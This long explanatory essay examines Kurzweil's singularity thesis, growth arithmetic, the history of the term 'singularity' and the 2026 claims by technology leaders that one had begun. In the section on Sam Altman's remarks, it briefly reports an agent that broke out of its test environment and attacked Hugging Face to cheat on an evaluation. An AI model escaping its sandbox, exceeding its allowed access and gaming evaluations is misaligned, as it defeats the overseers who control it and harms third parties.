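# Kurzweil's Singularity Thesis and the Comparison of AI with the Industrial Revolution

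## Kurzweil's thesis, the comparison with the Industrial Revolution, and the arithmetic of growth

Ray Kurzweil (born 1948) is an American inventor and author who expects machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and people to merge with far greater machine intelligence by about 2045. He calls the merger the singularity, a word that more generally means a period when technological change, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, becomes too fast for people to follow or predict. Economists ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) will change growth and work at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and how fast. They use the term Industrial Revolution for the change in British production from about 1760 to 1840, after which sustained growth in income per person became normal. A singularity and a new industrial revolution are different events, and either could happen without the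 other.

### Kurzweil and his books

Kurzweil made his name with machines that handle language and sound. In 1974 he founded a company whose software could read printed text in any ordinary font, and two years later he unveiled a machine that read books aloud to blind people. His publisher, Penguin Random House, also credits him with the first CCD flatbed scanner, a synthesizer that could recreate a grand piano, and early speech recognition software with a large vocabulary. Google hired him in 2012, and the publisher gives his title there as Principal Researcher and AI Visionary. *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (Fortune, 2026) lists him as an adviser to Subsense, which works on brain-computer interfaces.

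Kurzweil's forecasting grew out of his work as an inventor. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) recalls concluding in the 1970s that most inventions fail because they arrive at the wrong time, even when engineers can make them work. He began to model how fast processors, memory and communications were improving so that he could design products around parts that did not exist yet. In the 1980s he extended these models decades ahead. His first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, ended by predicting that machine intelligence would become indistinguishable from human intelligence in the first half of the twenty-first century. He says he found it hard to look beyond that.

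In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse by text so well that a judge cannot distinguish it from a person. He also described a world of 2099 in which humans and computers had merged. His essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) set out the mechanism behind these changes, with a mathematical model of computing power, and defined the singularity as change so fast that it is "a rupture in the fabric of human history". *The Singularity Is Near* combined these ideas into one long argument and brought the date of the transformation forward to 2045.

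Kurzweil kept both dates in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, but changed the emphasis. In 2005 he wrote about billions of nanobots, robots a few millionths of a metre across, working in the brain's capillaries. The sequel focuses more on a link between the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, and computers in the cloud, which he expects in the 2030s. After it came out, he told the radio programme Science Friday that he was sticking with 2045 and saw no reason to change 2029, although AI would probably pass the Turing test sooner. He does not regard the merger as abandoning humanity, and he told Fortune in November 2026 that AI is "a way of us expanding who we are".

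### The thesis as four claims

Stripped of its many side predictions about medicine, virtual reality and the colonisation of space, the thesis is a chain:

1. Technology accelerates. Each generation of tools helps people build the next one, so the pace of improvement itself rises. Kurzweil calls this the law of accelerating returns and regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution.
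2. Computing power reaches the scale of the human brain. Kurzweil measures computing in calculations per second (cps), usually per $1,000 of hardware. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. That gave 20 million billion cps for one brain, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023.
3. Human-level AI follows by 2029. The term means AI that matches skilled people across nearly all mental tasks; many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Kurzweil's own marker for it is the Turing test.
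4. People merge with much greater machine intelligence by 2045. By Kurzweil's reckoning the nonbiological part of a person's mind will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part once the cloud link exists, and the expansion will reach many millions-fold by 2045.

Kurzweil's later claims depend on more assumptions than his earlier ones. His prediction of brain-scale computing follows closely from the law of accelerating returns, applied to hardware. Human-level AI also requires software. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that hardware was necessary but not sufficient, and that the most promising way to get the software of intelligence was to copy the design of the brain. The merger further requires machines that can improve their own designs and a physical connection to living neurons good enough to carry thought. A reader could therefore accept cheap brain-scale computing and doubt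 that human-level AI will arrive on time. Another could expect machines to surpass people by 2029 and keep improving while people stay as they are. This second reader would believe in superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best humans in nearly every field, but not in Kurzweil's singularity.

### What economists are comparing

Economists who compare AI with the Industrial Revolution are making a claim about output, productivity and work, which they state in measured quantities. Two of these quantities need explaining.

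Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. Economists adjust it for inflation before comparing years. GDP per head is GDP divided by the population, so if GDP grows by 3% while the population grows by 1%, GDP per head grows by about 2%. GDP per head tracks average income but does not show who receives it, so wages and jobs need separate study.

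Total factor productivity growth is the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not account for. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year in which hours worked rise by 1% and the stock of machines and buildings by 3%. Economists weight each input by its share of income, commonly about two-thirds for labour and one-third for capital. The extra labour accounts for roughly 0.7 percentage points of growth and the extra capital for 1 point. The remaining 1.3 points are growth in total factor productivity. Economists usually use this figure to measure technical progress, though it also includes the effects of better management and errors in the data.

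In these terms, the question is how much AI will raise the growth of total factor productivity and GDP per head, over how many years, and what will happen to workers in the meantime. The boldest answer is explosive growth, in which world output grows by roughly 30% a year, about ten times faster than today.

Economists who read Kurzweil noticed early that his subject overlapped with theirs. In October 2026, while reading a debate about AI and growth, the Australian economist John Quiggin realised that he had sketched the relevant analysis in his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. He reposted the review as *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026).

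### Why either claim could hold alone

Even if AI never matches people across the board, and nobody ever connects a neocortex to a data centre, AI might still take over enough clerical work, design and research to raise the growth of GDP per head from 2% to 4% a year. Average income would then double in 18 years instead of 35, and whole occupations could vanish within one working life. An economic historian might well rank that with the Industrial Revolution, which did not depend on machines that could think.

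Even if a machine passes the Turing test in 2029 and people extend their minds by 2045, as Kurzweil expects, economic output might barely change for years if such machines cost more to run than the workers they could replace. GDP might also fail to capture much of the change, since it counts what people sell, and people might use their extended minds for thoughts that nobody buys. Or production might still depend on something that intelligence does not make plentiful, such as land, energy or a particular person's time.

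How much that last possibility matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input or good can replace another. Formally, it is the percentage by which buyers shift the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Two brands of petrol have a very high elasticity. Bicycle frames and wheels have an elasticity near zero, because a workshop with a thousand frames and two wheels can build only one bicycle.

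An example shows why economists care about this elasticity. Suppose a firm uses equal amounts of machine and human work, with equal weight in production, and machine work then increases a hundredfold while human work stays fixed. In the standard formula, output rises about thirtyfold if the elasticity is 2 and tenfold if it is 1. If it is 0.5, output does not quite double, and no amount of additional machine work can raise it past double. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input limits total output. A bottleneck task is one that AI cannot yet do and that holds down total output however cheap the other tasks become.

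The claims also require different evidence. Computing power per dollar and Turing test results bear on Kurzweil's chain of argument, while the economists' comparison depends on national accounts, productivity statistics and wages. The two arguments come closest on human-level AI, since a cheap machine able to do nearly every mental task would remove many bottlenecks at once.

### Growth rates and doubling times

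Doubling times show the effect of compound growth more clearly than annual percentages do. A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. For small rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives a close approximation. At 2% a year a quantity doubles in about 35 years, at 10% in about 7, and at 30% in just over two and a half. Over a century, annual growth of 2% multiplies the starting amount by about 7, growth of 10% by nearly 14,000, and growth of 30% by some 250 billion.

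The conversion also works in reverse. Kurzweil reports that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote his 2024 book as when his 2005 book appeared. That is thirteen and a half doublings in eighteen years, or one every sixteen months, which is equivalent to growth of about 68% a year.

Doubling also makes late change look sudden. Kurzweil illustrates this with a lake where the lily pads double every few days. The owner goes on holiday while they cover less than 1% of the water, thinking it safe to leave. By the time he returns, seven doublings have increased the pads 128-fold, and they cover the whole lake.

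In BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, Kurzweil complains that economists expect technology to advance 1, 2, 3, 4 when it really goes 1, 2, 4, 8. Any constant percentage rate produces exponential growth like that in the second series. An economy growing at 2% a year is therefore growing exponentially, as is a computer industry that doubles its performance every year, but the economy takes 35 years to double and computer performance takes one.

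### Three curves that speed up

Writers on this subject use "exponential" for anything that rises steeply, which obscures distinctions that matter to claims about infinite growth. In exponential growth, the percentage growth rate stays constant. In double exponential growth, that rate rises exponentially with time. In hyperbolic growth, it rises with the quantity's current size.

All three start in the table at a size of 1 and grow continuously, at an initial rate of 2% a year. In the double exponential column, the rate doubles every 25 years. In the hyperbolic column, the rate is always 2% multiplied by the current size, so the size after t years is 1 ÷ (1 − t/50).

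| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 40 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 45 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 49 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 50 |
| 49.9 | 2.7 | 8.6 | 500 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 8.7 | no finite value |
| 100 | 7.4 | about 50,000 | no value |

For the first forty years, an observer with imperfect data could hardly tell the double exponential from the hyperbolic curve. After that they diverge sharply, because their doubling times shrink at different rates. The hyperbolic quantity takes 25 years to double, then 12.5, then 6.25, halving each time. These intervals add up to 50 years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 50. The double exponential's doubling times also get shorter (24 years, then 14, 10 and 8), but too slowly for their total to stay below any limit. Its growth rate depends on the date, so both the rate and the size are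 finite on every date. No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic formula has to stop fitting the facts at some point before its final date.

Kurzweil introduces the mathematical meaning of "singularity" with the function y = 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero. The hyperbolic column follows that curve, with x as the fraction of the fifty years remaining. His own forecast, however, is for double exponential growth in computing. He bases this on a doubling time that fell from about three years in the early twentieth century to about one year by its end, and he writes that the growth rates will remain finite, though extraordinarily large. In the 2024 book he calls "singularity" a metaphor and adds that "exponential growth does not imply infinity". He uses 2045 for the year by which he expects human thought to have expanded beyond what people today can comprehend, rather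 than for a date at which a formula breaks down.

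## What the word "singularity" means, and whether one has begun

Kurzweil took the metaphor of a singularity from earlier writers, who were not thinking mainly of a merger between people and machines. The differences in meaning became important in 2026, when several heads of technology companies announced that a singularity had begun or was about to begin. Whether they were right depends on which event they meant by the word, and some of them seem to have meant more than one.

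### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

As far as anyone knows, the mathematician John von Neumann was the first to apply the word "singularity" to technology. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the quickening pace of invention, which appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism, though he didn't use the word. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

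Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, connected the word with the mechanism. He had used "singularity" in a magazine piece and a novel before he addressed a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would soon produce minds greater than human ones. He listed four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up along with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain.

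Vinge expected a break because of an analogy with evolution. Natural selection is slow because it tests solutions on living animals. People can test them in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such tests even faster would surpass people roughly as far as people have surpassed other animals. Vinge called this "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". A novelist himself, he had noticed that novelists who extrapolated carefully kept reaching a future they could not imagine, and that this future kept getting nearer.

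Vinge thought von Neumann had meant ordinary progress, only faster. Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he wrote, the world would get a glut of technical riches and never properly absorb them.

Kurzweil cited all three men in his 2001 essay but disagreed with Vinge about whether people can make meaningful statements about life after the singularity. Kurzweil thinks they can, and he makes such statements in several books. Because he expects growth rates to stay finite, he sees "no discontinuity, no rupture" in the mathematical sense. In his view, the change would look like a break only to someone whose intelligence stays fixed, not to people who merge with their technology and become smarter along with it.

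The idea of merging humans with machines was not new either. Vinge spent much of his essay on what he called intelligence amplification, which he thought was probably an easier way to create superhuman minds than AI alone, because it builds on brains that already work. He saw merging as one way to bring about the singularity, while for Kurzweil the singularity consists of the merger itself.

### Four events and how to test for them

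| Whose meaning | The event | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Good | AI designs better AI, which designs better AI still | If the human researchers stopped work, would each new generation still improve on the last, without the gaps between them growing longer? |
| Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence drives change that people cannot foresee | Do well-informed forecasts for the next year or two fail across most fields, even with wide margins of error? |
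| Kurzweil | People join their brains to far larger machine intelligence | Does most of an ordinary person's thinking run on hardware outside the skull, over a direct link? |
| Economists | Growth rises sharply and stays high | Do national accounts show growth in output per head far above its past range for many years running? |

Any of these events can happen without the others. An intelligence explosion could run for months inside one company's data centres before it affected national output. A growth boom that arrived just as economists had forecast would pass their test but fail Vinge's. Vinge's test also has to specify that superhuman minds are the cause, because other events can upset many forecasts too, as the financial crisis of 2008 did. The economists' test is the easiest to apply, and William Nordhaus has devised more detailed versions that also use investment and capital's share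 of income.

A singularity is a change in the pace or character of events, whereas human-level AI and superintelligence are levels of ability, so human-level AI that was too expensive to use would not bring about a singularity. Superintelligence is also a loose term. Vinge distinguished a "weakly" superhuman mind, which thinks like a person but much faster, from a "strongly" superhuman one, which thinks better. He doubted that speeding up a dog's mind would ever produce a human insight. A machine may also beat everyone at one activity, as chess programs have done for decades, without being superintelligent.

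### How Vinge's dates have fared

Vinge opened his essay by predicting that within thirty years people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so later in the essay Vinge gave dates. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030.

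The thirty years ran out in March 2023, and on a plain reading the forecast failed. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recalls that a few years ago people mocked the leading models because they could not reliably multiply numbers. A defender might reply that Vinge promised only the "means", and that the chips and training methods of 2023 were the means, since laboratories have built much stronger systems with their descendants. That may turn out to be true, but nobody could have checked it in 2023, and a forecast that people can only score years after its deadline is of little use.

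The predicted range of 2005 to 2030 could still prove correct. The event did not occur before 2005, and 2030 is four years away. Good had thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before the end of the twentieth century, but none was built.

Vinge did better with the symptoms he told his audience to watch for. He expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs, and talk of the singularity to become commonplace as it drew near. He also said that if the singularity was not going to happen, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate such complex design work. That did not happen, as the 11,200-fold gain in computing per dollar between Kurzweil's two *Singularity* books shows. The spread of the word is weak evidence, however, because executives who grew up reading Vinge and Kurzweil can make the idea commonplace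 regardless of what machines can do.

### The declarations of 2026

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, told the *Moonshots* podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity", LaPresse (2026) reported on 7 January. He compared it to an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole past which nothing returns. At the end of the month, when AI agents were chatting to one another on a new social network called Moltbook, Musk called this "just the very early stages of the singularity" (Fortune, 2026). By the summer he was citing AI's abilities as evidence. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes him: "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity."

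The second of those sentences does not follow from the first in any of the four meanings, because superhuman skill at many things may not alter the pace of change. Musk may eventually be right, but he has made such announcements so often that another one is not evidence that a singularity has begun. Electrek (2026) notes that in 2024 he expected artificial general intelligence by 2025, then moved the date to 2026. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, traces Musk's talk of the singularity back to 2017.

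Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, used a more careful image. Against Moloch's *AI Radar #27* quotes him as expecting people to look back on this time and realise that they were "standing in the foothills of the singularity". He was claiming that the approach to the singularity had begun and the singularity itself was still ahead.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July: "We are now, like, in the singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, discussed the remark alongside an incident from the previous week. An agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in order to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, said in the article that this was not a singularity, because the agent was pursuing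 a task people had given it rather than goals of its own, it could not sustain itself, and OpenAI could still shut it down. Jackson is right about the incident, but he was using another meaning of the word, machine independence. None of the four tests requires that; an intelligence explosion, for example, could happen entirely under human orders.

By December Altman was again placing the singularity in the future. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" on a podcast released on 6 December. He seemed to be waiting for full recursive self-improvement, the loop Good described. He called it a button that nobody had yet pushed, and he was not confident that pushing it would go well for people. He wanted governments to limit how far machine intelligence may outrun human intelligence, so that "we can still understand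 and make good predictions about the future". This comes close to asking that AI stop short of Vinge's singularity. Altman's July remark is harder to interpret, because he had argued in a 2025 essay that the transformation would be gradual, and someone who sees the singularity that way could say in the same year that it has begun and that it is about to begin.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the fullest case that the singularity has begun. In the Per Jacobsson lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Bangkok on 17 October, he said, "The singularity is here." He published the text in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), with an introduction that places the world in the "early stages". He defined the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people find it hard to keep up. His evidence included AI contributions to long-standing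 mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and the output of Anthropic's own researchers, who now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

Clark quoted Vinge's line about discarding models, but his own definition is weaker. People who struggle to keep up may still have a rough idea of where things are going, and Clark must believe that they do, since he advises finance ministries on what to prepare for. He also did not mean that Good's loop had closed. According to Wisdom of Crowds, which recorded a conversation with him in New York, Clark gives 2028 as the date for recursive self-improvement if pressed.

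He also cited a projection that US output would reach about $44 trillion by 2030, the highest of three scenarios. 新智元's *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the lecture, gives a projected baseline of $33.5 trillion without extra help from AI, and projections of $34.1 trillion, $36.3 trillion and $44.4 trillion as AI takes over more knowledge work. In the top scenario, growth reaches 15.4% a year around 2030, which would double the economy in just under five years but is only half the rate economists call explosive. If growth did rise that much and stayed there, the economy would be well on the way to meeting the economists' test. The lowest scenario adds less than 2% to output by 2030, which would be hard to detect in the statistics.

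### Stripe's business figures

Stripe, which processes online payments for more than five million businesses, is the one company that put a date on the start of the singularity. Its chief executive, Patrick Collison, opened a conference on 29 April by calling the date "day 119 of the singularity". He added, in Stripe's *Opening remarks and product keynote*, that the company was being "a bit tongue in cheek", but only a bit. In a letter to investors on 19 August, Stripe (2026) wrote that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity", and that it had been operating on that basis since.

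Many people know a stronger version of the sentence. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, has Stripe's founders announcing that "the world had entered the singularity". The founders actually described a planning assumption, and they called the term fuzzy and perhaps overworked. They set aside the grander forecasts and pointed to a large bend in long-run trends, such as the rate at which people start companies. Their usage was therefore close to the economists' meaning.

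Some of its figures are irrelevant. Collison told the conference that payments through Stripe had grown by 34% to $1.9 trillion, while the world economy grew by 2%. Those payments were from 2025, so they cannot show that anything changed on 1 January 2026. The increase was about $480 billion, or only 0.4% of world output, and even that share is too high, because payment volume counts the full price of every sale while GDP counts only the value added at each stage. Some of the sales must also have moved to Stripe from other payment companies. Stripe's net revenue rose by 41% in the first half of 2026, but that is little evidence of how other businesses did.

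The figures on new firms are more interesting because they compare 2026 with the year before, and they show that something did change for people who start internet businesses. Kahn reports that incorporations through Atlas, a Stripe service for setting up companies, more than doubled. New sign-ups rose by 50%, the largest jump in Stripe's history, and the median new customer in 2026 earned 50% more than the previous year's had at the same stage.

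It is unclear how far that extends beyond Stripe. The company acknowledges "selection effects", meaning that innovative businesses are more likely to choose it, and MBI Deep Dives' *Stripe’s “Singularity” and the Divergence from Adyen* describes it as the payment partner of choice for much of Silicon Valley. The Nasdaq Economic Institute, whose analysis of US census data Kahn cites, found growth mainly in one-person firms, whose number had risen by 20% since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. Collison's own chart also shows that the number of new businesses on Stripe jumped at the start of the pandemic and never fell back to its old level, so a lasting increase can happen without a singularity.

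Stripe's evidence therefore gives weak support to the economists' meaning, and is what one would expect if AI had made it much cheaper for one person to run a company. It is not evidence about self-improving machines or about people merging with them. A lasting rise in growth also takes years to establish, and as of December 2026 only eleven months had passed since the singularity began by Stripe's account. Altman doubts that national accounts would measure the event properly. He told his December interviewers that AI might push prices down so far that GDP falls while people live much better, in which case the economists' test would miss the change he considers most important.

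### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics provides much stronger evidence. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of papers in which an AI model solved open problems from most areas of the subject. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviews the release. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372. The model solved 63% of those in full and special cases of another 27%. 42% had a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Only 21% were counterexamples, and most of the rest were general proofs. Each result took on average about three hours of ordinary computing for a paying ChatGPT user, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

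On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. In early December djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. As recently as mid-2025, AI's most prominent achievement in mathematics had been a gold medal in a contest for high-school students.

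This evidence supports Vinge's meaning most, because professionals' expectations about their own field were wrong. Tim Santens, one of the mathematicians whose responses appear in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought one of the results "complete science fiction". Another, Roman Sauer, was stunned to find a favourite trick of his own used in the solutions to two problems that he considered as far apart as problems can be.

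Even so, this is one discipline, and Vinge was talking about the future as a whole. Mathematicians also understood more of what was happening than the word "singularity" suggests. They had posed the problems, could tell what the model had proved, and knew that it had produced nothing publishable on nine out of ten of the questions OpenAI gave it. But they did not understand the proofs, which some of them expect to take months or years to work through. That fits Clark's definition, under which people find it hard to keep up, better than Vinge's. A fairer test of Vinge's idea would be whether the forecasts that mathematicians revised after October prove accurate. If they do, mathematicians needed to revise their own models but not discard them.

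The October results offer economists little so far. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of them. He mentions a new algorithm for the Fourier transform, a standard tool in signal processing, but its theoretical gain is so slight that he does not expect anyone to deploy it soon. He has no doubt that some of the ideas will find practical uses in later years, once people understand them. That prediction is subject to the same bottleneck of human understanding, unless people hand the job of understanding to AI as well.

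The proofs do not show whether Good's loop has closed, either. A model that can prove hard theorems may well be good at AI research, but evidence for the loop has to come from the laboratories that build the models. Axios reported in August that people at those laboratories were still choosing the research goals, checking the results and overseeing the computing infrastructure.

Kurzweil's merger with machines is even further off, since the mathematicians of 2026 have the same brains as before and the machines have pulled ahead of them. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil asked whether progress would eventually become too fast for humans to keep up with. His answer for "unenhanced humans" was "clearly so".

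## The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil expects progress to outpace unenhanced people because of the law of accelerating returns. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his thinking, describes the law as his grounds for calling the singularity inevitable and not merely likely. The law combines two claims. The first is that technology speeds up its own progress, and the second, which is much harder to defend, is that nothing will stop it from doing so for a long time.

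### The argument of 2001

Kurzweil's 2001 essay starts from the idea that each generation of tools helps people build the next. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he gave the example of computer design. Engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but later engineers used workstations that handled much of the detail. He added that innovators try to improve things by multiples. Doubling the speed of a fast machine adds far more calculations per second than doubling the speed of a slow one.

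As computing becomes cheaper and more useful, people also invest more in improving it. Kurzweil argues that this raises the growth rate itself, so growth becomes double exponential, whereas better tools alone would make it exponential.

Kurzweil accepts that no single method improves for ever. Each follows an S-curve, with slow gains at first, then rapid ones, then a levelling off as the method nears its limits. In his view, the overall trend continues because a new method takes over and starts its own S-curve. He expects the successor to come in time because, as an essay in *Celebrating: 15 Year Anniversary of the Book the Singularity Is Near* (2020) explains, research money moves to it when the old method matures, and it usually works already in some small market. During the 1950s, for example, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller without losing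 the vacuum. By then, around 1960, transistors were well established in portable radios.

Kurzweil argued in 2001 that technology can keep growing because it draws on two resources that are hard to exhaust: the knowledge people have already built up, and the variety of ideas and market conditions from which new methods come. He was answering critics who expect its growth to stop, as a rabbit population in a new habitat stops growing when food and space run out. Matter and energy set a final limit, but he thought computing would take a couple of centuries to approach it.

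### Five ways of building a computer

Intel co-founder Gordon Moore observed in the 1970s that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years. Smaller transistors also switch faster, so Kurzweil counted Moore's law as a fourfold gain every two years, or a doubling every year. He then plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, including machines older than the chip.

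The machines Kurzweil plotted used five methods in turn, which were electromechanical calculators like those of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these. The points curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth looks like a straight line. Computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the end of the century.

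Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would end no later than 2019, when transistors would be a few atoms wide, and that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would take over. Chipmakers kept adding transistors after 2019, though more slowly and at greater expense. They now stack memory in many layers, as he expected, but most processors are still flat pieces of silicon. The old method has therefore lasted longer than he predicted, which is good for his trend, but the industry has not yet moved to a sixth method, which would test his theory.

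### The model and a misprint

Kurzweil turned the argument into equations. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

V = C₁W and dW/dt = C₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = C₁C₂W. Knowledge and computing power then grow at the same constant percentage rate, which is ordinary exponential growth. The solution for knowledge is W = W₀ · e^(C₁C₂t), where W₀ is the starting amount.

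To make the growth accelerate, Kurzweil adds N, the spending on computation, and assumes that it grows exponentially at a rate k. New knowledge now depends on how much computing people buy as well as on how powerful it is, so dW/dt = C₂NV. With the constants gathered into a, this becomes:

dW/dt = a · e^(kt) · W

Dividing both sides by W shows that the growth rate is a · e^(kt), which itself rises exponentially. Integrating gives a true double exponential:

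W = W₀ · exp[(a/k)(e^(kt) − 1)]

The 2001 essay gives a different solution, which includes the expression (C₃^(C₆t))^(C₇t). Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so this equals C₃^(C₆C₇t²), an exponential in t squared. Its growth rate is proportional to t, so it rises by the same amount each year, while the growth rate of a double exponential rises by the same percentage each year. If the rate is 20% in year 50 and 40% in year 100, by year 200 it is 80% on the t-squared curve and 160% on the double exponential.

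Kurzweil gave the correct solution in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book. The slip did not affect his dates, because he took them from a separate curve that he had fitted to the historical machines:

cps per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This is a double exponential, and it gives about 10^16 cps for 2023, roughly the level at which he put the human brain.

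The fitted curve poses a more serious problem for the model meant to explain it. In the model, the growth rate is proportional to spending. The growth rate on the fitted curve rose 3.4-fold over the twentieth century, so spending should have risen 3.4-fold too. Instead, it rose from the cost of some tabulating machines to about a trillion dollars a year, by the appendix's estimate. Most of the extra money must have gone into keeping the growth rate from falling, as one would expect if each doubling is harder to achieve than the last, but the equations have no term for this increasing difficulty. The growth rate also hasn't kept rising. Computing per dollar doubled every sixteen months between Kurzweil's two *Singularity* books, more slowly than the yearly doubling he reported for the 1990s.

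The outcome also depends largely on the assumptions. Kurzweil calls V = C₁W conservative, because independent inventions multiply one another's effects. But if computing power is proportional to W raised to any power above one, the equations reach infinity at a finite date. The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised to find this in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, since he had expected no such result for anything between V = W and V = W². In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* he tried dW/dt = W(1 + ln W), where the right-hand side grows only a little faster than in proportion to W, and got a double exponential that never reaches infinity. Kurzweil's appendix uses the same equation to derive his result a second way, though the solution printed there, exp(e^t), should be exp(e^t − 1).

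Kurzweil rejects the infinite cases because matter and energy appear to be finite and because the historical trends match a double exponential. That is reasonable, but he is using the data to choose the equation, so the equation is not independent evidence that the trend will continue.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's best-known conclusion from the law is that the twenty-first century will bring on the order of 20,000 years of overall progress at the rate of the year 2000, about a thousand times as much as the twentieth century did. He assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade.

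If the rate of progress is 1 in 2000 and doubles every decade, it reaches 2 in 2010, 4 in 2020 and 1,024 in 2100. Applying each decade's final rate to the whole decade gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress at the 2000 rate. This overstates the total, because the rate reaches those levels only at the end of each decade. If the rate rises continuously, the total is the integral of 2^(t/10) from 0 to 100, which is (10 ÷ ln 2) × 1,023, or about 14,800 years.

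| | Each decade at its closing rate | Continuous doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in the 21st century | 20,460 years | 14,800 years |
| Progress in the 20th century | 20 years | 14 years |
| Time to make the next 100 years of progress | 25 years | 30 years |

All three figures in the first column appear in rounded form in Kurzweil's book. The choice of method makes little difference to his case, since the later century's figure is 1,024 times the earlier one's either way. He also wrote in 2001 that the acceleration is accelerating, which would make the total larger.

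Kurzweil predicted in his book that the world would make another twenty years of progress in the fourteen years from 2000 to 2014, and the same again in the next seven. In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess continues the halving and finds that the reasoning soon becomes absurd. This happens because 14 + 7 + 3.5 and so on adds up to 28 years, which would put infinite progress in 2028. But Kurzweil did not say that the halving continues. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, successive blocks of twenty years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the total time has no upper limit.

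A more basic difficulty is that there is no unit for measuring progress. By Kurzweil's rule, one year of progress in 2026 should equal about six years of progress around 2000. Mathematicians might agree after this autumn's results, but few people could say the same of housing or air travel. Computing does not supply a unit either. On Kurzweil's own fitted curve, the rate of progress takes 57 years to double if progress means doublings of computing power, but only about a year if it means calculations per second added. The ten-year figure refers to what he calls paradigm shifts, meaning changes in people's basic methods, so it depends on which changes someone decides to count.

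### The countdown chart

Kurzweil's most famous chart of these shifts is "Countdown to Singularity". Each point is a milestone in biological or human history, from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago the milestone occurred, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line. The gaps shrink from two billion years, between the first life and the first complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

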